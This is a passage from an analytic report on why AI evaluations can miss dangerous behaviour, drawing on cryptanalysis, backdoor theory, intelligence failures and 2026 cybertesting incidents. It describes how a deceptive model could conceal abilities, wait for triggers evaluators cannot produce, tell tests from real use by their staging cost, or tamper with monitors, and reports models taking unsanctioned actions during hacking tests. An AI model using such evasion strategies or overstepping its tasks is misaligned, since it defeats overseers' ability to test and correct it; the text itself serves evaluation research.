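Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tested whether images contain useful patterns that people don't perceive. They changed ordinary photographs slightly so that a trained network put each one in the wrong class. For example, a photograph of a dog might still look like a dog to anyone, but the network would classify it as a cat. They then relabelled each photograph with the wrong class, so the dog was labelled "cat", and trained a new network on these images.

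Every label in the new training set looked wrong to a person. In the version where the visible content pointed consistently to the wrong class, the new network still classified about 44% of ordinary test images correctly, against 10% for guessing among the ten classes. The network should have learned nothing useful about real cats if the tiny changes were meaningless, so the changes must have contained patterns that help to identify a cat. Preetum Nakkiran then showed that changes can also fool a network without containing any such pattern, so these patterns explain only some of the errors.

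People may be slightly sensitive to such changes without realising it. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two barely altered versions of a photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People picked, more often than chance, the version that had been altered to make a neural network see a cat, even when neither looked like one. The effect was small, and nobody has shown that it could change an important decision. But it is a regularity of human psychology, and a person checking the pictures for manipulation would see nothing wrong with them.

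### Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They compared its internal activity on strong and weaker lines of play and extracted patterns that distinguished the two. They kept only the patterns that seemed absent from human games and that a weaker network could learn from examples.

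Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The study, which appeared as a preprint in 2023, had few puzzles per player and no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. It still suggests that strong players can learn at least some of what a better player has discovered. The grandmasters probably did better because the researchers had discarded any idea they couldn't teach to another network, so the result doesn't indicate how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn.

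### Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI in 2026

Cryptography is a harder test of whether AI can find what experts miss, because experts spend years trying to break each other's designs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years in a competition run by the US standards agency, NIST. An Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in the field.

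HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but not whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Mythos found one, which cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

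The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that the attack applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It therefore looks like a strategy the reviewers overlooked and might have found with more time, rather than one they could not have found.

Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack covers only 7 of the full cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling, so it has no practical use. At first the model made no serious effort and answered that "there's nothing easy to find". It made progress only after several messages urging it to look for new ideas. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have recorded that the model had no such ability.

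In late November, Anthropic released further results on lattice cryptography. The main one is a quantum algorithm for some problems involving structured lattices, on which several of NIST's new "post-quantum" standards depend. Its running time grows much more slowly with problem size than that of earlier attacks.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that the attack does not threaten the standards at present. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even their smallest versions. The standards also gain strength by adding components of a fixed size, while the algorithm's advantage appears as each component gets larger. CIRG nevertheless expects the attack to improve. Anthropic found no better attack that would run on an ordinary computer, and some of its other results strengthen the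 case for unstructured lattices. NIST (2026) assessed the work and remained confident in its standards.

A separate set of discoveries, still unpublished, concerns cryptography in current use. On 2 December, three US government cybersecurity bodies (ONCD, NSA and CISA) revealed that American AI companies had told the government about them. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and exactly when they made the discoveries. They say that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

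Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also treats the discovery and the lattice research as separate. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was "not in the same ballpark", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

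Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are involved from the NSA's advice to operators of sensitive networks. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect many web connections, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes these curves but not RSA. Bellovin (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* on SMBlog, and adds that AI systems have apparently made no progress on factoring large numbers. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA does not say in its guidance that anyone has broken or weakened the listed algorithms, none of which was approved for US national security systems anyway. The inference is plausible, but nobody has officially confirmed it.

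Whichever algorithms are affected, they had these weaknesses all along. Until this year, evaluators who saw an assistant upload records encrypted with one of these algorithms would have had no reason to object. In this case, the evaluators had also asked their models to look for weaknesses, and the models reported what they found. A model concealing a weakness could have reported that there was none. Mythos reported this about AES by mistake.

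### Discovery by thought and discovery by experiment

AI systems will probably find hidden regularities more easily in cryptography than in the physical world. A system can search for a mathematical weakness using only its own computer, but discovering a new physical effect usually takes experiments. Thompson's program, for instance, needed roughly 250,000 trials on a real chip. A developer who controls a system's laboratory equipment can record and limit such trials.

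This protection is weaker for regularities in existing data. Google's network needed no new patient examinations, because hospitals and screening programmes had already taken the photographs. A system could also combine facts that are individually well known, as the Spectre attack does, and test the combination only once. Some experiments also look like ordinary work. The operators of a service that receives a million requests a day may not notice that one customer is measuring its response times.

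Most of the examples here show that a strategy can be unforeseeable, but not that it can be unrecognisable. Ophthalmologists learned to see differences between male and female eyes, engineers understood the Great Seal device once they could examine it, and anyone can run the HAWK attack on a small key and see that it works. These examples give little direct support to Yudkowsky's idea of strong uncontainability.

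Checking can still be much slower than discovery. Mythos took about a week to find its AES attack, but two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Unlike the HAWK attack, the AES attack takes too much computation to run, so they had to check it by following the argument. Evaluators who had to approve such a plan by the end of the day would be in much the same position as people who could never understand it.

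The historical record is also biased toward cases that someone eventually discovered. People know about the Great Seal bug because someone overheard its transmissions, and about differential cryptanalysis because two academics rediscovered it. If someone exploited a regularity that nobody else ever understood, the record would not include it, so nobody can tell from the record how rare such cases are.

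## Tests the evaluator cannot build or grade

The US Army could have tested its cipher machine for stray signals if anyone there had known to look for them. In other cases, evaluators may know exactly what would make a model misbehave and still have no way to put it in a test.

### A trigger that nobody can compute

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. In an example quoted by a commenter on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a model that behaves badly only when its input contains the solution to a puzzle like this one. In his example, even a tester who understands the model perfectly can't find an input that triggers the bad behavior.

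The model can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. Evaluators have to find the pair, which is much harder. If both primes are 1,024 binary digits long, as is usual for such numbers, there are about 10^305 candidates, so a test containing one randomly chosen prime has roughly a 1 in 10^305 chance of containing a factor. Running a billion of these tests every second since the Big Bang would raise the chance of success to only about 1 in 10^278. Real factoring methods are far faster than guessing, but nobody has factored RSA-2048 with them.

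The model may still encounter the factors later. Someone might find them with a large enough quantum computer or a better algorithm and publish them, or a stronger system might work them out itself. In another version of the example, the model waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. When that version appeared, evaluators couldn't have written the proof into a test, or even known that one existed. AI has since helped to produce a proof, in November 2026.

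More ideas for scenarios would not help here, because the evaluators already have the right one. One commenter suggests editing the model instead, changing "misbehave if you see the factors" to "misbehave" and watching what happens. Another replies that the model could deliberately obscure how it implements the rule, and that working out whether two circuits compute the same thing generally takes a great deal of computation. Evaluators also can't reject every model that has a suspicious rule they can't trigger, because some rules describe inputs that may not exist.

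Waiting is a better defence against the simplest version. Once the factors are public, evaluators can put them in a test too, and according to the post, overseers who check each action before the model takes it could then catch the change. But this defence fails if the model has already weakened the checks, and it assumes that the evaluators learn the factors no later than the model does.

The post acknowledges that the example is contrived. A real model would more likely respond to something ordinary, such as a date or a news event, which evaluators can at least try to fake.

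### Backdoors that testers cannot find

Christiano's evaluators know the trigger, but in a backdoored model the trigger is a secret that someone planted during training. The talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* explains that these models interest safety researchers because they behave almost exactly like ordinary ones until the trigger appears, much as a deceptive model might behave well until training is over.

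*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is as accurate as the bank wanted, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

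Suppose first that the bank has only query access, meaning it can submit applications and see the decisions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the company can then hide a backdoor in any model, however it was trained. They use digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature checker that runs alongside the real model and treats part of each application as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the decision. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original.

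The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography would fail without these one-way functions. The weaknesses that AI systems found in 2026 might break a particular signature scheme, but the company could switch to another.

A bank with full access to the model's weights might notice the checker, because this method doesn't hide it. The bank still couldn't trigger it, so it would be in the same position as the evaluators with RSA-2048.

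Hiding the backdoor itself from someone with full access is harder. The 2022 paper proves that it is possible for two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer:

- In a network that uses random Fourier features, the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the output layer. The company trains on the agreed data in the agreed way, but draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would be as hard as certain lattice problems. The proof uses lattices in general, while the algorithm that Anthropic released in November 2026 applies to structured ones, so the algorithm doesn't obviously weaken it.
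- For a random network built from ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables. Researchers call this problem sparse PCA.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the full-access result a proof of concept. They leave open whether the hidden pattern would survive if developers then trained all of the network's weights, as they normally do.

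Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out another weakness of the lattice version. Someone without the key can find misleading inputs even stronger than those the key provides. Their own construction avoids this and works for deeper networks. It also hides the backdoor better. Even a tester with unlimited computing power and all the weights could distinguish a backdoored network from one without a backdoor only slightly better than chance.

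This backdoor lets its owner take any input and produce a quite different one that the network treats as nearly the same. It works only if the network's first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, its later layers do not stretch or shrink differences too much, and its inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. Large language models are not built this way.

The proof also implies that every network of this kind contains such pairs of inputs, even if the trainer planted no backdoor and no key exists. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find the pairs without a key.

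### Whether training would produce such a model

These theorems show that models with unfindable triggers can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) rules out one route, in which an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers. If training plants the trigger rule, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover it. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way.

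Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

The defender's advantage depends on having labelled examples of the trigger, and evaluators looking for an unknown trigger usually have none. The result also does not cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers, as in the 2022 constructions, or write the weights directly. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a more general contest in which the trigger is chosen at random. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning, but defence becomes impossible if the models are complex enough that their workings can be disguised.

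A model could not learn the RSA-2048 trigger directly from labelled examples either, because nobody can supply an example that contains the factors. It might adopt the rule because someone described it, or as part of a plan that requires a signal its evaluators can't fake. Such planning is a much more specific worry than a rare flaw left over from training.

### Differences that the evaluator cannot see

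Sometimes evaluators can build the right test but can't tell a good result from a bad one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes this with partitions. An observer's partition sorts all possible inputs into groups, putting two inputs in the same group if the observer can't tell them apart. One observer is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. Often neither is sharper, because each separates some pairs that the other doesn't.

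Suppose there are four possible invoices. Each is for £100 or £200, and its signature is genuine or forged. The evaluator reads only the amount, so its partition has two groups. It sends each invoice to a model and accepts any reply with the same amount. The table shows the replies of three models.

| Invoice sent | Model that reads both, but hides it | Model that reads only the amount | Model that reads only the signature |
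|---|---|---|---|
| £100, genuine | £100, genuine | £100, genuine | £100, genuine |
| £100, forged | £100, genuine | £100, genuine | £100, forged |
| £200, genuine | £200, genuine | £200, genuine | £100, genuine (fails) |
| £200, forged | £200, genuine | £200, genuine | £100, forged (fails) |

The first two models give identical replies and pass every time, although only the first of them can spot a forgery. The third can also spot forgeries, and the evaluator can't, but the third fails because it can't read amounts.

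The first model's trick works for any set of inputs. If a model is at least as sharp as its evaluator, each of the model's groups lies entirely inside one of the evaluator's groups, so the model can work out which of the evaluator's groups an input belongs to. It can base its reply on that alone and give the same reply as the evaluator's peer, meaning a model with exactly the evaluator's partition. No test based only on replies can then tell the two apart.

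A model can't use this trick to appear more perceptive than it is. If two inputs look the same to it, it has to treat them the same way. If no reply is acceptable for both, it will get at least one wrong unless it replies at random, which gives it at most a one in four chance of passing both. A pass therefore sets a lower bound on the distinctions a model can draw but no upper bound, as Barnett and Thiergart argued for capabilities. Mahran adds that harder questions won't help if the evaluator can't see the relevant difference in the answers.

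Combining different evaluators can help. Together with the first evaluator, a second that reads only signatures would separate all four invoices. A model could then show that it can spot forgeries. But a model that hides this skill would fail on the two forged invoices, as would a model that can't read signatures, so the two evaluators still couldn't tell these models apart. An extra evaluator helps in this way only if it separates two cases that the others can't, so ten copies of the same AI judge distinguish no more than one does. A record that the model can't alter, such as a system log, also helps if someone checks it against what the model wrote.

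The theory simplifies real testing by assuming that a model always gives the same reply to the same input and keeps no memory between tests. The proof shows that a suitable set of replies exists, but not that the model could find it. To find it, the model would need information about what its evaluator can see.

The theory is also about distinctions, not strategies. A language model that can copy its prompt word for word counts as perfectly sharp, regardless of what it understands. Evaluators can miss a strategy even when they see every distinction in it. For example, a reviewer could easily tell apart all forty of the coding agent's changes and still not notice that together they opened up the payroll system. The theory fits unrecognisable strategies better, because in those cases the evaluator can't tell a harmful plan from a harmless one.

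### Situations that cost too much to stage

The model with the RSA-2048 trigger waits for a signal that evaluators can't produce at any price. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* argues that a model could get much the same protection by waiting for a situation that evaluators can't afford to fake. The essay assumes that the model is at least as competent as a smart human expert, has goals that conflict with ours, plans ahead, and knows roughly how developers test and use AI. Such a model could behave well by default, look out for opportunities, and act only on strong evidence that one is real.

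If a user claims to control a country's nuclear weapons and asks whether to threaten the world, the message could be a test that someone wrote in a minute. A familiar benchmark costs perhaps a few hundred dollars to run. The model should behave well in both cases, but an outsider would have to spend an enormous amount to fake a setting where it helps an AI company develop its next system, with access to years of research data, internal messages and working computers.

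A model could judge whether it is being tested from how often each situation is staged, without finding a mistake in the scenario. Suppose evaluators run 10,000 tests of the nuclear kind for every genuine message, but can afford to stage the AI company only once for every 1,000 times a model really works at one. A model that knew this could put the odds at 10,000 to 1 that the first situation is a test and 1,000 to 1 that the second is real. The cost argument is therefore a reason to expect important jobs to provide the evidence of real use that Kovařík and colleagues' coding assistant could wait for.

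Complicated fakes are also hard to keep consistent. For example, evaluators could replace today's date on every web page the model reads, but it would be difficult to convince the model that it is summer if online shops are selling Christmas decorations.

The essay considers several ways to keep a model from recognizing tests. Cutting off the internet only during tests would backfire, because internet access would then tell the model that it is in real use. Developers could restrict information in both tests and real use, but a model can't prepare someone's taxes without knowing their income. They could also add deliberate mistakes to real data, so that mistakes no longer give away a test. The essay argues against this because developers can only copy the flaws they know about and can't safely corrupt information that the task depends on.

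They are more hopeful about asking the model to cooperate, for instance by not probing its surroundings more than the task requires. Evaluators could treat a violation as a warning sign. However, some tasks would reveal that they are real even without probing, and a company eager to release a model may explain the warnings away.

The most promising option is to test models on the evaluators' real work. An AI company already has the internal data that an outsider would have to invent, but someone still has to prevent the model's actions in the test from having real consequences. A researcher who wants to know whether a model would sabotage a grant proposal might reuse a real one after the deadline, but the model could find the email confirming its submission. Even if a model can't distinguish tests from real use, it can still misbehave occasionally at random. If evaluators run N such tests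 before every real use, the odds are about N to 1 that they catch the model before it does harm, but in practice they are unlikely to test that often.

The essay's central claim, that the most important situations will usually be too expensive to stage, is a conjecture. It seems plausible for an outside tester with a small budget, but less so for the company itself. The presence of a company's genuine data can rule out a test by most outsiders, but not one that the company approved. The embedded evaluators that companies agreed to host in September could make such tests cheaper if the evaluators are allowed to use real projects.

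### Limits that apply without concealment

Waiting for an expensive situation requires a model that hides its aims. So does passing as the evaluator's peer, because a model that shows every distinction it can draw has no reason to imitate a less discerning one. A backdoor also involves concealment, but by the trainer, and the model may have no aims of its own. The RSA-2048 factors are equally hard to compute whether or not anyone is hiding anything, but a model is unlikely to end up with them as a trigger unless it, or someone who shaped it, wanted to avoid detection.

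Other limits apply to honest models too. The networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied contain inputs that nobody can find even when the trainer is honest. An evaluator who can't tell a forged invoice from a real one will also grade an honest mistake as correct. And if a realistic copy of the company's servers had cost too much, evaluators would have missed the office assistant's leak during the database move even after someone suggested looking for it.

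## Failures of imagination in intelligence and security

Surprise attacks have often succeeded against organisations whose job was to prevent them. In several well-documented cases, someone on the defending side had already described a similar attack, but colleagues had dismissed it as too difficult or too strange. Evaluators may leave scenarios out of a test for the same reasons.

### Germany's reviews of Enigma

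In the Second World War, the German armed forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine that scrambled letters with rotating wheels and a plugboard. German cryptographers repeatedly reviewed its security. In 1941, the army created a department to examine German cipher systems, according to Chris Intel Corner's *The War Diary of Inspectorate 7/VI* (2017). The reviewers kept concluding that nobody could solve Enigma, while British and American codebreakers were reading a large share of the messages.

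The Germans had evidence from the start of the war that Enigma had been broken. According to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a history that the NSA declassified in 2007, the Germans captured decrypted copies of their own messages after conquering Poland in 1939, and prisoners told them that Polish codebreakers had been reading Enigma. But the officers they questioned were too senior to know the details, and they never questioned the young mathematicians who had done the work.

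The Germans therefore looked for weaknesses themselves. They noticed that operators encrypted the setting for each message twice, which could sometimes reveal the key. Exploiting this would take a special machine or a long job on punched-card equipment. The reviewers doubted that the Poles had managed anything so large, but the Poles had built special machines for the purpose in 1938. The Germans changed the procedure in 1940 as a precaution, raised the number of letter pairs that the plugboard swapped from six to ten, and did not pursue the matter further.

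Ratcliff (2003), in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, blames statistics that neglected the practical mathematics of cipher machines. The number of possible settings could reassure someone because nobody could have tried them all. With ten pairs of letters, there are about 150 trillion ways to connect the plugboard, and the choice and starting positions of the wheels bring the total to about 1.6 × 10^20 settings.

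British codebreakers avoided searching Enigma's 150 trillion possible plugboard connections by guessing a phrase that a message probably contained, such as a standard heading. Enigma could never encrypt a letter as itself, so they could discard any position where the guess and the message had the same letter in the same place. With a 20-letter guess, this rules out just over half of the wrong positions. Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman then designed machines that ran through about a million wheel arrangements and rejected those that implied a contradictory plugboard.

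German studies concluded that an attacker would need about 30 messages sent on the same settings to break Enigma, and that its plugboard would withstand any attack the reviewers knew. An evaluator who has tried every known way of making a model misbehave could similarly conclude that the model is safe, and may be wrong because there are ways the evaluator doesn't know.

Between 3 and 11 August 1943, Allied forces turned up at every place where U-boats had arranged to meet. That month, a German agent in Washington also reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. The German naval command did not rule this out but preferred to blame radar and treason. An Allied prisoner had mentioned a very large "park" of punched-card machines, probably a garbled reference to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, but nobody followed this up.

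The Germans tightened their procedures, mainly to guard against spies and captured key lists. Meyer concludes that this made the codebreakers' work much harder, so precautions can help even when the people taking them are wrong about the threat. But the Germans never lost confidence in their teleprinter cipher, which the Allies were also reading.

The reviewers had found the weakness that the Polish attack exploited, but they discounted it because they underestimated the resources an enemy would devote to it. The British method comes closer to being unforeseeable. The reviewers don't seem to have thought of it, although it required nothing beyond the abilities of German mathematicians of the time.

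### Pearl Harbor

*Pearl Harbor Warnings*, from OLLI at George Mason University, reproduces the "war warning" that the US Navy sent its commanders on 27 November 1941. The Navy expected Japan to land troops in the Philippines, on the Thai or Kra peninsula, or possibly in Borneo. Japan invaded all of these places before the end of December. But ten days after the warning, Japanese carrier aircraft also attacked the American fleet in Hawaii, a target the warning did not list.

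American officers had thought of that attack too. In March 1941, Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, who commanded Army and Navy aircraft in Hawaii, wrote that an air raid launched from carriers was the most likely and most dangerous form of attack on Oahu.

In a foreword quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling criticized planners' tendency to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility they have never examined seriously looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and see no need to examine it.

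In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein measured something similar. They gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how many failures out of 100 each would explain. People who saw the full diagram put about 8 under "all other problems". Those who saw a version with several main branches missing put about 14 there, when they should have put about 47. Someone who checks a list of test scenarios for gaps may also underestimate how much is missing.

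Schelling also pointed out that the fleet, which the United States had based in Hawaii to deter Japan, gave Japan a target. A company could make a similar mistake by testing whether an AI model steals data but not whether it tampers with the monitor meant to prevent the theft.

Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian whose book Schelling was introducing, pointed out that people can tell which signals mattered far more easily once they know what happened. Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how a historical conflict ended rate that ending as more likely, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know. An officer reading the intelligence in November 1941 would have seen many reports pointing to Southeast Asia, and many of them were correct. But the officers' mistakes weren't all due to the flood of reports. In *Pearl Harbor*, a CIA article, Northridge also discusses national stereotypes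 and wishful thinking.

### September 11, 2001

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* lists imagination first among four kinds of failure that the attacks revealed. It also reports that several officials had imagined very similar attacks.

In 1996, a presidential commission on aviation security consulted experts widely but did not mention suicide hijackings. It focused on bombs aboard aircraft, which terrorists had recently plotted to use. In 1995, one of those plotters had told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters.

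In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters, but would need the president to tell them when they could fire, and there was no procedure for asking. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

The following year, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among their main scenarios. They judged it unlikely because they wrongly assumed that the hijackers' main aim would be to free prisoners, and a suicide hijacking would give them no chance to negotiate.

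Military planners at NORAD, which defends North American airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. They dropped the idea early on as too unrealistic and too much of a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

The 9/11 commissioners concluded that the government needed "a way of routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". They recommended methods that American intelligence had developed after Pearl Harbor but had mostly not applied to al-Qaeda. Analysts would work out how an enemy might attack, identify signs of the most dangerous plans, look for those signs and prepare defences.

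An analyst who planned a suicide hijacking from the terrorists' side would soon have seen that they needed someone who was willing to die and could fly a large jet, so the obvious sign to watch for was flight training. In July 2001 an FBI report described potential terrorists' interest in aircraft training in Arizona, and in August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The director of the CIA received a briefing on the arrest titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Nobody had set up the warning system to look for such signs, so the news had no effect on it.

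This is a good method, but the example benefits from hindsight. Before the attacks, analysts would have had to do the same work for truck bombs, boats, poisons and much else, without knowing which mattered. Clarke estimated that there were at least tens of thousands of terrorist warnings. He also admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had followed it immediately.

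### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, the US military tested new ways of fighting in a $250 million exercise that combined live troops with computer simulations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a rogue force in a country resembling Iraq or Iran. He knew American forces could intercept electronic messages, so he sent sensitive orders by courier and had airfields signal to aircraft with lights. He struck first when the American build-up convinced him that an attack was coming.

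Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that missiles from commercial ships and radio-silent aircraft destroyed 19 American ships, including the carrier, within ten minutes.

The American side had some warning. Van Riper writes in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) that he rehearsed on 26 July with about two-thirds of the aircraft and saw no reaction. He also quotes an intelligence summary from earlier that month, which describes training for near-simultaneous missile strikes on an important American ship. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiments and could see both sides, said in a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), that the American commander had sensed the strike coming but his staff had "absolutely no idea".

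The controllers decided that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and put the rest back into the game. From 29 July the exercise director took over many of the enemy's decisions. Controllers had enemy air-defence units switch on their radars so that American forces could strike them. They forbade Van Riper to use chemical weapons and scripted the surrender of two of four disputed islands. When the Americans couldn't find the enemy commander, the controllers scripted his location.

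General Buck Kernan, who oversaw the exercise, defended the restart on practical grounds, such as the fact that some transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. He also blamed the simulation for the losses. Real ships had to stay in set lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match, which put it much closer to shore than the Navy would normally fight. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defences, which had kept firing at civilian traffic.

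Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018) calls it "horrifically stupid" to let a victory stand under such conditions, but also calls the evidence confusing. The official report does not give these faults as the cause, and a naval analyst has claimed instead that Van Riper cheated by creating forces from nowhere. The U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the exercise as a "major milestone" and, according to Jones, calls the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful".

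If the simulation was that unrealistic, the sinking is weak evidence about how real ships would fare. Restarting was also reasonable, because the live troops would otherwise have had little to do. But the later American victory didn't show how the Americans would do against an enemy free to choose its own moves, even though Kernan had told the public beforehand that Van Riper could win. Misplaced ships also don't explain why the staff failed to foresee the strike.

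Evaluators have a similar choice when an AI model exploits a flaw in a test. They can reasonably fix the flaw and run the test again, but they learn less from the second result about what the model does when it finds a flaw. METR handled this well with GPT-5.6 Sol by publishing estimates with cheating counted both ways.

### Red teams and devil's advocates

A red team plays the attacker, while a devil's advocate argues against whatever the organisation currently believes. Cash distinguished a red team from an opposing force like Van Riper's, which fights one side of an exercise. He thought a red team should try to make an idea fail from the day someone starts writing it down.

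Before the war of October 1973, Israeli intelligence analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and they explained Egyptian troop movements as an exercise. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) lists three Arab-Israeli conflicts among his examples of missed opportunities to react to "unmistakable warnings". After the war, Israeli military intelligence made devil's advocacy permanent by setting up a small department to argue against its main assessments.

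That department did not prevent the surprise of 7 October 2023. Israeli officers had obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack more than a year earlier and judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. The department may still be useful, since nobody knows how many errors it corrected in other years. But people may find it easy to discount a colleague whose job is to disagree.

Some experiments suggest that assigning people to criticise a plan improves a group's decisions, but that sincere disagreement works better. In 1986, David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups working on a business case made better recommendations when some members had to criticise the proposals than when everyone sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the process. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions when a member sincerely disagreed than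 when someone played devil's advocate. Researchers could score the answers to these short tasks, but it is much harder to find out how many real attacks a red team failed to think of.

Scenario exercises can be useful even if they get the details wrong. Clarke's exercise had the wrong kind of aircraft, but it exposed a real problem with getting permission to fire. On September 11, the order to shoot down hijacked planes did not reach the pilots NORAD had sent up.

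Imagination can also produce false alarms. In 1976 the CIA allowed a panel of outsiders, Team B, to reassess Soviet military strength, and the panel overestimated several weapons programmes. Team B found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a new way of detecting submarines, but suggested that the Soviets might have done so anyway. An AI company that treated every imaginable strategy as likely would have trouble deciding what to test first.

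Even a good red team achieves little if the organisation can overrule it, as happened to Van Riper. Apollo Research fears the same could happen to embedded evaluators at AI companies.

### Human adversaries and AI systems

The defenders in these cases either had thought of the strategy or easily could have, with the partial exception of the British attack on Enigma. The cases are therefore better evidence that evaluators will overlook foreseeable strategies than that AI systems will find unforeseeable ones. They are also a biased sample, because historians write more about surprises than about attacks that defenders anticipated and prevented.

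The German reviewers dismissed an attack because it seemed too much work, a mistake that would be especially dangerous with AI. The amount of work can be a fair reason to doubt that a small team of people will attempt something, but it is a poor reason to leave out a scenario when the system could run as thousands of copies that don't get bored.

AI evaluators can put a model in the same situation thousands of times, which the US Navy couldn't do with the Japanese admirals, and they can examine the model's internal workings. But the Navy knew that Japan was hostile, while evaluators may not know whether the model they are testing has harmful aims.

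Human defenders could also imagine themselves in the attacker's place. Van Riper could play an enemy general because he had been a general. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that his concern about aircraft as weapons came more from Tom Clancy's thrillers than from intelligence warnings. Clancy could invent a plausible hijacker because hijackers are people, but Vinge found that he could not write a character much smarter than himself.

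## How failures that tests missed are turned into new tests

Evaluators can turn a failure they did not foresee into a new test. They investigate what happened, write a scenario that recreates the conditions, and run it on the next model. In the summer of 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all did this after models in their cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organisations.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden data called the flag. The evaluators had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full capability.

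### Assumptions that had gone stale at AISI

In late July, AISI ran one such challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol.

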